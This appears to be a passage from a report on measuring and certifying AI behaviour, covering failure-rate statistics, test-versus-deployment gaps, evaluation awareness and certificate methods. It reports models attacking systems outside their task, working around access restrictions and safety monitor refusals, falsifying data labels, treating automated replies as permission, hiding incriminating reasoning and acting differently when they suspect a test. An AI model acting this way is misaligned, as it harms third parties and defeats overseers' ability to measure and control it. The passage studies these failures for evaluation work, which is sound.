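The second condition fails when some runs start with a better plan than others. Suppose a task has four stages. Half of all runs begin with a workable plan and get through each stage 20% of the time, while the other half never get through any stage. An evaluator who starts a fresh agent at each stage will measure 10% every time, multiply the four rates, and report 1 in 10,000. But every run that passes the first stage has a workable plan, so it also has a 20% chance at each later stage. The true success rate is $0.5\times0.2^4$, or 8 in 10,000, which is eight times the estimate. Starting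 each stage from the state in which a successful run finished the previous one would avoid this error, but collecting those states takes many more runs.

### How consistent are a model's errors?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models that fail do so in the same way each time. They ran each question at least 30 times with different seeds and divided the error into two parts:

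$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

A model's error can be split into bias, which repeats across runs, such as always choosing the same wrong answer, and variance, which changes from run to run. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if its mistakes have nothing in common.

Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family were tested on questions about science, general knowledge and AI risk, and on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks taken from real software projects. In every setting, the variance share was larger on questions or tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. When asked one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer in nearly every run.

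Difficulty could explain this pattern, since models reason longer about harder questions. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared longer and shorter runs on the same question, split at the median length. The longer runs were again more inconsistent, although the two groups had similar accuracy. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget affected consistency much less than this natural variation in length.

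In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, but they were not always more consistent. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions, where variance made up a smaller share of the total error. On the hardest questions that share stayed the same or rose, although the trend was noisy.

If a task has one check that the agent fails with probability $q$, the squared bias is $q^2$ and the variance is $q(1-q)$, so the variance share (variance divided by the sum of the two) is $1-q$. Over many tasks, the share is $W/r$, where $W$ is the average variance within a prompt and $r$ is the failure rate. It is high when failures are spread thinly over many tasks and low when a few tasks fail nearly every time.

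The formula also shows that a high variance share can simply mean that failures are rare. A check that fails once in 1,000 runs has a share of 99.9%. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a model can have a lower error rate and higher incoherence at the same time. This effect is unlikely to explain their main result, though, because models were wrong more often on the questions with the longest reasoning.

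Hägele and colleagues expect failures on long, hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They also found that combining several answers makes errors more consistent. This method suits questions better than actions, because an agent can't repeat an irreversible action, such as deleting a file, and then choose the most common result. The study used models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

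### When the test and real use differ

Even if an evaluator counts whole runs, the result applies only to the situations in the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is very hard to make sure results are informative about other settings.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes safety tests of its flagship model, shows how much the setting matters. The table compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on several kinds of unwanted behaviour.

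| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked planted systems outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused unwanted effects in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with a written policy on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Tried to get past a safety monitor's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Acted in a seriously objectionable way on past coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

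A developer who knew the failure rates in only one row could not have predicted those in the others. Sol's rate was almost 500 times as high in the first row as in the last, and the improvement from Sol to Astra ranged from about twofold in the last row to more than fivefold in the third. One extra set of instructions more than halved Sol's failure rate in office work but hardly changed Astra's. OpenAI chose or designed many of the situations to provoke failures, and it warns that such rates don't describe normal use.

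If a test differs from real use only in how often each kind of request occurs, an evaluator can correct for it by weighting each kind's failure rate by its share of real requests. Suppose that risky requests fail 10% of the time and ordinary ones 0.01%. A test with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of about 5%. If only one real request in 1,000 is risky, the weighted rate is about 0.02%. This correction works if the test covers every kind of request and each kind fails as often in use as in the test. It can't correct for a new tool, a different set of instructions or a kind of request missing from the test.

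Measured rates can also fail to hold when an agent has more computing available in real use than it had in testing. Tests usually limit how much computing an agent may use, and AISI found that raising the limit changes which tasks agents can complete. A one-hour test therefore doesn't measure what an agent does when a customer lets it work for a week.

Sometimes the test also differs from what its designers intended. In Zero Energy, a mistake in a router's settings let the models reach protected parts of the network more easily than AISI had planned. The success rate of 12 out of 12 comes from a network with that mistake, which had automated protection but no human defenders or real users. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

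### Tests built from past traffic

Developers can make a test resemble real use by building it from records of past use. The last row of the table comes from such a test, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks on which its employees had used Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it kept the conversation up to the final turn and had each model write a new final turn. A turn can include many actions, so another language model simulated the tools, sometimes running code in a reconstructed copy of the employee's workspace.

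A monitor then read each model's reasoning and gave the turn a severity level from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. OpenAI counted 73 flags at this level for Sol and 34 for Astra, a fall of 53%. If we treat the flags as independent, the 95% interval for the fall is about 29% to 70%. The interval for Astra's own rate is 0.043% to 0.088%.

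These intervals are narrow because the test was large. Neither model received a level 4 flag, which marks behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. By the $3/n$ rule, the rate of such flags is below about 1 in 18,000 turns. A busy coding product could serve that many turns in minutes, so even 54,218 tasks are too few to rule out rare but serious failures.

The total number of flags can also fall while flags for one behaviour rise. Astra had fewer flags for deception and for sending data where it should not go, but more for searching for passwords and other credentials. A company that cares mainly about credentials would learn little from the lower total.

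OpenAI checked how realistic the simulation was by showing a judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, the original and simulated versions of a task and asking which was real. The judge chose the simulated version as the real one 42.6% of the time. The figure would be 50% if it could not tell them apart, so the simulations were good but not perfect. A more capable model might notice more differences.

A more basic limitation is that the simulation keeps other models' turns from the original conversations, so Astra starts each final turn from a situation it may not have created. If Astra tends to make a questionable decision early in a conversation and build on it later, the test will miss the later consequences. OpenAI also limited the test to tasks whose files it could reconstruct, and it says the results are most useful for judging risk inside the company, because outside customers use the product differently.

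After release, a developer can check a forecast from past traffic by running the same monitor on real traffic and comparing the rates, which isn't possible for most safety tests. A fall in real flags close to 53% would support using the method for the next model. OpenAI's account of the simulation doesn't include this comparison, so its forecast is still untested. The comparison could also mislead, because employees may give a stronger model harder tasks, which could raise the failure rate even if the model behaved better on every old task.

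### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model realises, or suspects, that it is in a test. Evaluators usually measure it by counting how often the model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's runs at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

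Evaluation awareness was much less common in tests based on past traffic. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, Astra showed it in 9.6% of tasks and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI removed every task on which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. OpenAI also measured how often a model reasons about its grading or monitoring, and found almost no difference between the simulation and real traffic.

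Models can find many clues about where they are running. In a test that AISI described in April 2026, despite countermeasures, an open-source agent in a closed environment worked out which organisation was running it and who one of the staff was, and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research.

Awareness matters only if it changes behaviour. Let $a$ be the share of test runs in which the model believes it is in a test, $f_1$ its failure rate in those runs and $f_0$ its failure rate in the others. Let $a'$ be the share of real tasks in which it wrongly believes the same thing. If the runs are otherwise alike, the measured rate $m$ and the real rate $r$ are

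$$m=a f_1+(1-a)f_0,\qquad r=a'f_1+(1-a')f_0$$

and the difference between them is

$$m-r=(a-a')(f_1-f_0)$$

If a model behaves differently on tasks it classifies as tests, a larger evaluation can't reduce the resulting difference between the measured failure rate and the rate in use. Suppose that a model fails on 1% of the tasks it classifies as real and on none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies half the evaluation tasks as tests, but no tasks in use, the evaluator will measure a failure rate of about 0.5%. With a million runs, the 95% interval would be about 0.49% to 0.51%, which excludes the true rate of 1%.

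Even a precisely measured failure rate may not hold in real use. In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. In another 20,000 runs, where the prompts explained the harm that false labels would do, Astra falsified none. Sampling error is tiny, with an interval of 0.10% to 0.27% for the 17 failures. But Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often suspected a test and the evaluation lasted only three days.

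Counting only the runs in which a model shows no sign of recognising the test may not fully correct for awareness, because a model can recognise a test without writing so. If 506 of 1,000 clean runs showed awareness, the other 494 would give an upper limit of about 0.6% instead of 0.3%. But if the model had recognised 99% of the runs, only ten would count, and the upper limit would be about 26%. OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there, so the absence of a remark is becoming weaker evidence that the model is unaware. The runs that a model doesn't recognise may also be unusual in other ways, such as being shorter or easier.

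The error can go in either direction. A model that expects a grader may be more careful than usual, which makes the measured rate of unwanted behaviour too low. A model that thinks nothing around it is real may be more careless, which makes the rate too high. OpenAI mentions both possibilities. It uses the term "oversight gaming" when a model acts on its reasoning about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. OpenAI identifies these cases by having another model read the reasoning, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove what caused the behaviour.

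A more direct test would vary how realistic a task looks and keep everything else the same. If the failure rate stays constant as clues that the task is a test are removed, the model's awareness of being tested probably has little effect. If the rate changes, the evaluator learns the direction of the error, but not what the rate would be with no clues at all.

### Unrequested attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulation

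All of these problems affect a result that AISI published on 28 September 2026. AISI tested whether models would stay within their instructions during a difficult cybersecurity exercise. It counted how often a model went outside the exercise and completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that the target depends on). Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports rates of 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

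In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI ran every test in simulation, with other language models supplying the replies from tools and websites. AISI normally used the highest reasoning setting and switched off the safeguards that would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. Some runs started mid-task, from a summary of earlier work of the kind agents write when they run out of context space.

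Help Net Security reports these rates without the number of runs, which the confidence intervals depend on. The percentages would fit 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs of each model, for example, or 140 and 30 in 480. OpenAI gives counts for two versions of the same evaluation. Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions left open whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The table gives Clopper–Pearson intervals for all of these counts.

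| Result | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, internet access left open | 12.0% (60 of 499) | 9.3% to 15.2% |
| Astra, internet access ruled out | 0.4% (2 of 500) | 0.05% to 1.4% |
| Astra, later figure, if from 48 runs | 29.2% | 17% to 44% |
| Sol, later figure, if from 48 runs | 6.3% | 1.3% to 17% |
| Astra, later figure, if from 480 runs | 29.2% | 25% to 33% |
| Sol, later figure, if from 480 runs | 6.3% | 4.3% to 8.8% |

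If Astra and Sol had the same attack rate, a difference as large as the one observed would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, even with only 48 runs each. So it is reasonable to conclude that Astra attacked more often than Sol in this test.

The rates for Astra alone range from 0.4% to 29.2%. A clearer statement about internet access was enough to cut the rate from 12.0% to 0.4%. These are the two versions of the test with known run counts, and the 11.6-point difference between them is about twice the width of the wider of their two intervals. AISI also made its simulation more realistic between the earlier tests and the published results, which may be one reason the later figure is higher than 12.0%. An interval describes how much the rate would vary if someone repeated the same test, so it doesn't cover changes to the test like these.

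Which model does better also depends on the test. In OpenAI's own exercise with planted systems, Sol attacked targets outside its task 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. The other exercise ranked the models in the opposite order, although both tested whether a model stays within the limits of a hard cybersecurity task. OpenAI had warned that its result covered only two planted services and was limited evidence about other tasks.

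To predict attacks in real use from the AISI figure, an evaluator would need at least two more numbers:

$$\text{rate in use}=P(\text{situation})\times P(\text{attack}\mid\text{situation})\times P(\text{safeguards fail}\mid\text{attack})$$

AISI measured only the middle term, the rate at which a model attacks once it is in a given situation, and it chose a situation similar to ones in which models had misbehaved before. If one task in 100,000 led to such a situation and the safeguards missed 1% of attacks, about three attacks would get past the safeguards in 100 million tasks. Those two rates are invented, and either could be wrong by a factor of 100. Running the simulation more often would improve only the estimate of the middle term, which is already the best known of the three.

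The simulated user also affects the middle term. OpenAI reports that Astra often asked for permission before it acted, in 81% of cases on one count, and received an automated reply. According to Help Net Security, the reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. A real supervisor might have refused Astra permission, but would have had no chance to stop Sol or GPT-5.5, which never asked.

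AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of the result. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it is sure that nothing is real, the test gives little evidence of how it would act against real targets. But models can be wrong about this. In earlier incidents, models from other companies wrote that parts of their environment were simulated and then took real actions outside their instructions. If a model can mistake real use for a simulation, $a'$ in the formula for awareness is above zero, and the model may do in real use whatever it does when it believes it is in a simulation.

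AISI had direct evidence that this kind of behaviour also occurs outside simulations. It had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards against misuse switched off. The 10 runs are 8.2% of the total, but that figure combines models that behaved very differently and comes from a single challenge, so it does not estimate how often such actions would happen on other tasks.

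AISI got the idea for the simulated test from incidents of this kind, and it says that information about past failures is valuable for assessing new models. It also acknowledges that such a test is limited to failures somebody has already seen, and that finding new kinds of failure before they happen remains an open problem.

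## What does a certificate of behaviour guarantee?

A failure rate depends on the prompt distribution, the judge and the probability of each output. A certificate therefore has to name the prompt distribution, the judge and everything that determines the output probabilities, which means the model version, the decoding settings and the surrounding system, including the system prompt, tools and filters. It must also state the bound on the failure rate and the confidence in that bound. Finally, it needs an expiry date, because users' requests change over time even if the developer changes nothing.

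Below is a sample certificate for an imaginary company that sells kitchen appliances and runs a customer-service assistant.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | weights file with a stated checksum |
| Decoding settings | temperature 0.7, no truncation, at most 1,000 tokens |
| Surrounding system | system prompt 12, no tools, no filter |
| Prompt distribution | first messages from customers in September, one per customer |
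| Judge | two trained reviewers; an answer fails if either finds dangerous advice in it |
| Evidence | 10,000 prompts drawn independently, one answer each, no failures |
| Bound | at most 3.0 failures in 10,000 answers |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Expiry | 31 December, or the first change to any entry above |

The certificate rests on 10,000 independent trials with no failures, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate of $1-0.05^{1/10{,}000}\approx3.0\times10^{-4}$. At a million queries a day, this is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 300 expected failures daily. The certificate covers only first messages, so it gives no bound for the fifth message of a long conversation.

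### What a change does to the sample certificate

If the company rewrites the system prompt to make the assistant friendlier, the probability of every output may change, so the 10,000 clean answers are evidence only about the system before the edit. The edit may be harmless, but its effect can't be predicted from its length, as with the clearer statement about internet access in the simulated test of GPT-6 Astra.

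The effect of a higher temperature is easier to calculate. Suppose every failure comes from a single choice between a safe token and a dangerous one. Going from temperature 0.7 to 1 raises the odds of the dangerous token to the power of 0.7, which turns 3.0 in 10,000 into about 3.4 in 1,000. The certificate allowed up to 300 failures a day, and the new setting could produce 3,400. This calculation assumes that all prompts are equally risky. If a few prompts caused all the failures, the increase would be smaller.

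Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, also voids the certificate, even if the examples are product manuals that have little to do with safety, so the company needs a new test. If it uses only 500 prompts and sees no failures, the new upper bound is 0.6%, or about 6,000 failures a day. It can't add these 500 answers to the earlier 10,000, because the earlier answers came from a different model.

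### Certificates for a prompt distribution that someone has to write

The kitchen company can draw its prompts from real messages, but nobody has a complete list of manipulative conversations or rainy road junctions. To certify behaviour in such situations, an evaluator has to write down how to generate them. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) designed a programming language for this, called *Lumos*. A Lumos program stores the building blocks of prompts in a graph, a set of items with links between related ones, and draws items at random with stated weights.

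One program tests whether a chatbot stays safe through a three-turn conversation. Its items are harmful questions, with links between those that have similar meanings. The program picks a question at random, follows links to two more, and asks the model all three in order. The judge accepts the run only if all three answers are safe. In another version, the program moves to a question further from the attacker's goal when the model refuses and to a closer one when it complies. This attacker adapts within a conversation, but separate conversations are still independent, so the usual statistics apply.

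Let $p$ be the probability that the judge accepts a run. If the evaluator makes $N$ independent runs and the judge accepts $k$ of them, the Clopper–Pearson limits computed from $N$ and $k$ satisfy

$$P\big(p_{\text{low}}\le p\le p_{\text{high}}\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

where $1-\delta$ is the confidence, such as 95%. The model, decoding settings, program and judge must all stay fixed. Lumos starts every run from the same state with fresh random numbers, and it places two conditions on outside tools. They may not carry information from one run to the next, so a judge that is itself a language model needs a new session each time. They also have to treat the same input in the same way throughout the test, which rules out a judge that its provider updates halfway through.

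Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test how well two small models, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, answer questions about images from a driving simulator. The table gives the 95% limits on the share of correct answers under greedy decoding. Each test reportedly used 200 scenes.

| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
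| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? | Llava | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| Does a building block the route? | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

In Chaudhary and colleagues' test of right turns in heavy rain, the road was clear in every scene, so every wrong answer was advice against a turn that the car could have made. They emphasise Qwen2-VL's result on this test and describe its answers as unsafe, but in the example they print, the model advised against turning because visibility was poor. Since "yes" was always the right answer about turning, a model that answered yes regardless of the image would have scored 100%. Llava's braking score in clear weather is more worrying, because some of its errors were failures to stop for a barrier.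 The judge counted these failures and the wrong answers about turning equally.

The results also show why a certificate should include its raw counts. The paper reports a score of 83.2% for Qwen2-VL's right turns in clear weather, which is impossible with 200 scenes, and an interval of 50% to 62%, which is narrower than 200 scenes allow. The number of scenes probably varied. The 95% confidence level applies to each interval separately. For all 12 intervals to hold together with 95% confidence, the upper limit on the worst result would have to rise from 10% to about 12%.

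Another experiment measured how often Qwen-3 4B kept a person's email address private when random manipulative instructions came before the request. With one ordinary sampled answer per prompt, the lower and upper bounds on this rate were 94% and 99%, so the chance of a leak was between 1% and 6%. Chaudhary and colleagues then used *BEAVER* to compute sound bounds for each prompt over all the outputs the model could produce, and combined the results for 50 prompts at a time. Over ten such tests, the bounds averaged 52% and 76%, so the chance of a leak was at least 24%. Chaudhary and colleagues explain that the first result applies only to the model's default decoding settings. Both results could be right, and either could appear in a certificate that omits the decoding settings.

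### Guarantees for a model with a filter

Developers often put a filter behind a model, and a certificate can cover the two together. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies such a combination with conformal methods, which use trial runs to set limits on future errors. One of these methods, conformal risk control, chooses a system's settings so that its average risk stays below a target.

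Suppose a filter has a strictness setting $\lambda$, and making it stricter never lets more failures through. The developer runs the system on $n$ calibration requests. For each request and each setting, the loss $L_i(\lambda)$ is 1 if a harmful answer gets through and 0 if not. The developer then picks the least strict setting for which

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\;\le\;\alpha$$

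where $\alpha$ is the target. With 999 calibration requests and a target of 1%, this allows nine failures. The extra 1 stands for the next request, which the formula treats as a failure because nobody knows its result yet. If that request comes from the same population as the others, it could equally well have been any of the 1,000, so its expected loss is at most $\alpha$. The argument needs no assumption about how the model or the filter works.

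This guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn, and an unlucky set can still lead to a poor setting. Kang and colleagues therefore use a version that limits the chance of bad luck. A guard model, which is a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, gives each answer a risk between 0 and 1. Let $\hat R$ be the average risk over $N$ calibration runs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true average risk is no higher than the value $\hat r>\hat R$ that solves

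$$h(\hat R,\hat r)=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N},\qquad h(a,b)=a\ln\frac ab+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

The function $h$ measures how surprising an observed average $a$ would be if the true average were $b$. Kang and colleagues also compute a second limit from the binomial distribution and use the smaller of the two. With an average risk of 5% in 1,000 runs and $\delta=5\%$, the limit is about 6.6%. If the average risk is zero, the formula reduces to the rule for zero failures, $1-\delta^{1/N}$.

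The theorem is stated as a limit on the risk of each output, but its proof limits only the average risk. Suppose 10% of outputs are certain to be harmful and the rest are harmless. The average risk is then 10%, so a limit of 12% on the average would be correct, even though one output in ten has a risk of 100%. Under a second theorem, a developer can divide the permitted chance of error among several settings, test them all and keep those that pass.

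The filter runs while the model is writing. It divides the answer into claims, typically at full stops and line breaks, and the guard model scores each claim once it is complete. If a claim looks too risky, the system returns to the end of the previous claim and samples again.

In its basic form, this procedure does not give the same distribution as discarding every unacceptable answer and starting again from the beginning, although Kang and colleagues state that it does. Suppose an answer is equally likely to begin with A or B, and both openings are acceptable. After A, 90% of continuations are acceptable, and after B only 10% are. If the system started again after every unacceptable answer, 90% of the accepted answers would begin with A. With the filter, only 50% would, because it resamples the continuation but keeps the opening. The risk limit still holds, because the calibration runs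 measure the system's actual behaviour.

In tests on two public sets of harmful requests, with endings designed to defeat safety training, the measured risks stayed below the calculated limits. Every certified setting also stayed below a target of 10%, more than 300 times the bound in the sample certificate. The filter took about 7 seconds per answer, or under 5 when it stored intermediate results, compared with over 40 seconds for writing ten answers and choosing the safest. Kang and colleagues say they used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 13 billion parameters, but Meta never released a 13-billion version, so readers can't tell which weights produced half of the results.

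The greatest weakness is that the same guard model filters the answers and scores their risk. If it fails to detect a kind of harm, the filter lets that harm through and the calibration counts it as safe. A guard model that rated everything as perfectly safe would produce a certified risk close to zero. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the guard model, and that new kinds of request or attack may invalidate it. A change to the language model, the guard model or the filter's thresholds also requires a new calibration.

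### Noise that makes a guarantee possible

When this filter can't find an acceptable claim after several attempts, it adds random noise to the model's stored internal state and tries again. Kang and colleagues prove nothing about the effect of the noise. In image classification, however, a method called randomised smoothing can produce a guarantee by adding noise.

The program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the top label has a probability of at least $p_A>\tfrac12$. Then no change to the image smaller than

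$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can change which label is the most probable. $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p_A$ of a bell curve lies. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p_A=0.99$, the radius $R$ is about 0.58, where distance is the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels. The guarantee works because a slightly different image produces almost the same cloud of noisy copies, so the votes can shift only slightly. The evaluator estimates $p_A$ by counting votes and uses a lower confidence limit.

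The method suits classifiers because they choose from a short list of labels, so votes for each label can be counted. Two good answers from a chatbot rarely match word for word, so votes can't be counted in the same way. Small changes are also harder to define for text than for images. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but adding the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request. Noise for text has to delete or replace characters or words, so the guarantee covers only a limited number of edits, and an attacker can rewrite the whole request.

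### Guarantees about the judge

Certificates based on counted failures assume that the judge is right, or that the evaluator knows how often it is wrong. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, give an upper limit on a judge's error rate. Unusually, they compute the limit from the same labelled examples they used to train the judge. Good results on training data normally prove little, because the judge may have memorised the answers.

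PAC-Bayes theory deals with this by charging a model for its complexity. Lamb and colleagues start with an existing guard model, leave its weights alone and add a trained adjustment that takes only $K$ bits to describe. So few bits can't store the answers to thousands of examples, so a judge that does well must have learned something more general. Let $\hat R$ be its error rate on $n$ labelled examples and $R$ its true error rate. In a form equivalent to the one that Lamb and colleagues use, the theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\beta$,

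$$h(\hat R,R)\;\le\;\frac{K\ln 2+\ln\dfrac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\beta}}{n}$$

where $h$ is the same function as before. The limit holds for all possible adjustments at once, so the developer can try many and keep the best, as long as $K$ includes the bits needed to record the choice.

One adjustment to Llama Guard 3, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, took 80 bits to encode, plus 11 to record its length. If a judge with a 91-bit adjustment were wrong on 15% of 792 examples, the upper limit on its true error rate, at 95% confidence, would be 33.5%. With the same error rate on about 300,000 examples, the limit would be 15.8%.

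The experiments covered five guard models and four public sets of labelled answers. The table gives the range of results across the five models with the most compact type of adjustment.

| Data set | Training examples | Error in a separate test | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14–20% | 36–40% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13–20% | 26–31% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 14–28% | 18–32% |
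| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16–21% | 17–23% |

This method could not certify the most accurate judges. LoRA, an ordinary fine-tuning method, reduced the test error on BeaverTails to about 14%, but its adjustments took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to encode, and the limit on the error came out at 100%. A developer could instead keep some labelled examples out of training and compute a limit from the judge's errors on those. Lamb and colleagues found that this simpler method gave the tighter limit on the two smallest data sets once they set aside about 10% of the examples. Their own method is most useful when a developer can't spare that many.

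The guarantee holds only if the model that writes the answers keeps the same weights, decoding settings and system prompt, and the prompts come from the same distribution. Fine-tuning the kitchen company's assistant would therefore also void a certificate for its judge, even if the judge had not changed. The developer would have to label a new sample of answers and recompute the limit.

Even a valid limit of 17% on the judge's error rate would not support the sample certificate's bound. The error rate combines missed failures with false alarms, and at the certified bound only 3 answers in 10,000 are failures. A judge that missed every failure but raised no false alarms would have an error rate of 0.03%. The certificate instead needs a limit on the share of failures the judge misses, and establishing that limit requires many labelled failures.

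### Certificates based on proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different kind of evidence, with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. If $W$ is the world model, $\pi$ the AI system and $\varepsilon$ the permitted risk, the proof establishes that

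$$P_W(\pi\text{ violates the specification})\le\varepsilon$$

For a warehouse robot, the world model might cover its weight, its brakes, the friction of the floor and how fast people walk. The specification might require the chance of hitting anyone in an hour to be below one in a billion. No feasible number of test runs could establish this, but a proof might, and it would cover every situation in the world model, including untested ones.

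The subscript $W$ is the main point of dispute. Suppose the world model's probability for any event can differ from the real one by up to $\eta$. The most that anyone can then conclude about the real world is

$$P_{\text{real}}(\pi\text{ violates the specification})\le\varepsilon+\eta$$

If the proof gives an $\varepsilon$ of one in a billion but experiments can only show that $\eta$ is below one in 1,000, the real guarantee is about one in 1,000. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes this objection without the mathematics in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. In his view, the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather researchers work directly on which threats concern them.

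Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs work on fully specified systems of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules. He concludes that people should be extremely sceptical of claims that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats. The specification is just as hard to write when the harm depends on meaning. Engineers can define a collision in terms of positions and speeds, but nobody has a mathematical definition of misleading medical advice. A developer could use a trained classifier as the definition, but the proof would then guarantee only that the classifier doesn't flag the advice, and the classifier can be wrong.

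*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by supporters of the proposal, treats these two critiques as the most substantive. They point out that the proposal doesn't always demand a complete formal proof, since a procedure that calculates a limit on the risk, with a known rate of convergence, would also count as a verifier. They also argue that ordinary engineering standards developed in a world without powerful AI attackers. Such attackers could search for any weakness that tests had missed, so defenders would need proofs that cover every attack of a given kind. AI may also make the mathematical work take much less effort.

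The argument about attackers is a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't make the world model more accurate, and an attacker would look for actions whose effects the model predicts wrongly. If proofs took less work, $\varepsilon$ would fall and world models could perhaps be more detailed, but measuring $\eta$ would still take experiments. The proposal is therefore strongest where engineers build most of the environment themselves, as with computer chips and software.

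Unlike any of the statistical certificates, a proof could also remain valid after the developer fine-tunes or replaces the AI. The proof would concern a gatekeeper, a separate program that blocks any action outside the specification, so it wouldn't rely on how the AI behaves.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to develop this idea through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. Its call for proposals described a plan to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs and demonstrate gatekeepers for other AI agents (ARIA, 2025). The agency later cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop the machine learning. ARIA's *Funded projects* calls this change a strategic pivot. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA (2025) explained that several leading AI models in a row had exceeded expectations, and that it would more likely than not have found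 no team worth funding for the next phase. The decision is therefore not evidence that the proofs had failed. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now concentrates on its software tools, and the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics.

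## Can developers meet what laws and certification schemes ask for?

Developers can meet most current requirements, because these mainly concern documents, procedures and audits of those procedures. None of the main rules in Europe, the United States or Britain sets a maximum failure rate for a language model, so a developer can comply with nearly all of them without the kind of technical certificate described in the previous section. The last column of the table records any mention of randomness, probability or statistical confidence.

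| Law or scheme | What it requires of developers | Maximum failure rate | Randomness or confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | testing, a declared level of accuracy, a conformity assessment | none; developers choose thresholds | "probabilistic thresholds", but no confidence level |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | evaluation, including adversarial testing | none | none |
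| Illinois SB 315 | a published safety framework, risk summaries, a yearly audit | none | none |
| New York RAISE Act | a published safety framework, risk and incident reports | none | none |
| California SB 813 | nothing; the state designates expert assessors | none | none |
| California AB 1405 | nothing; auditors must register | none | auditors must explain any claim that their methods are reliable |
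| White House Accord | voluntary controls, an outside evaluator, a board committee | none | none |
| UK assurance roadmap | nothing; it is a plan for a market | none | none |

### The EU AI Act

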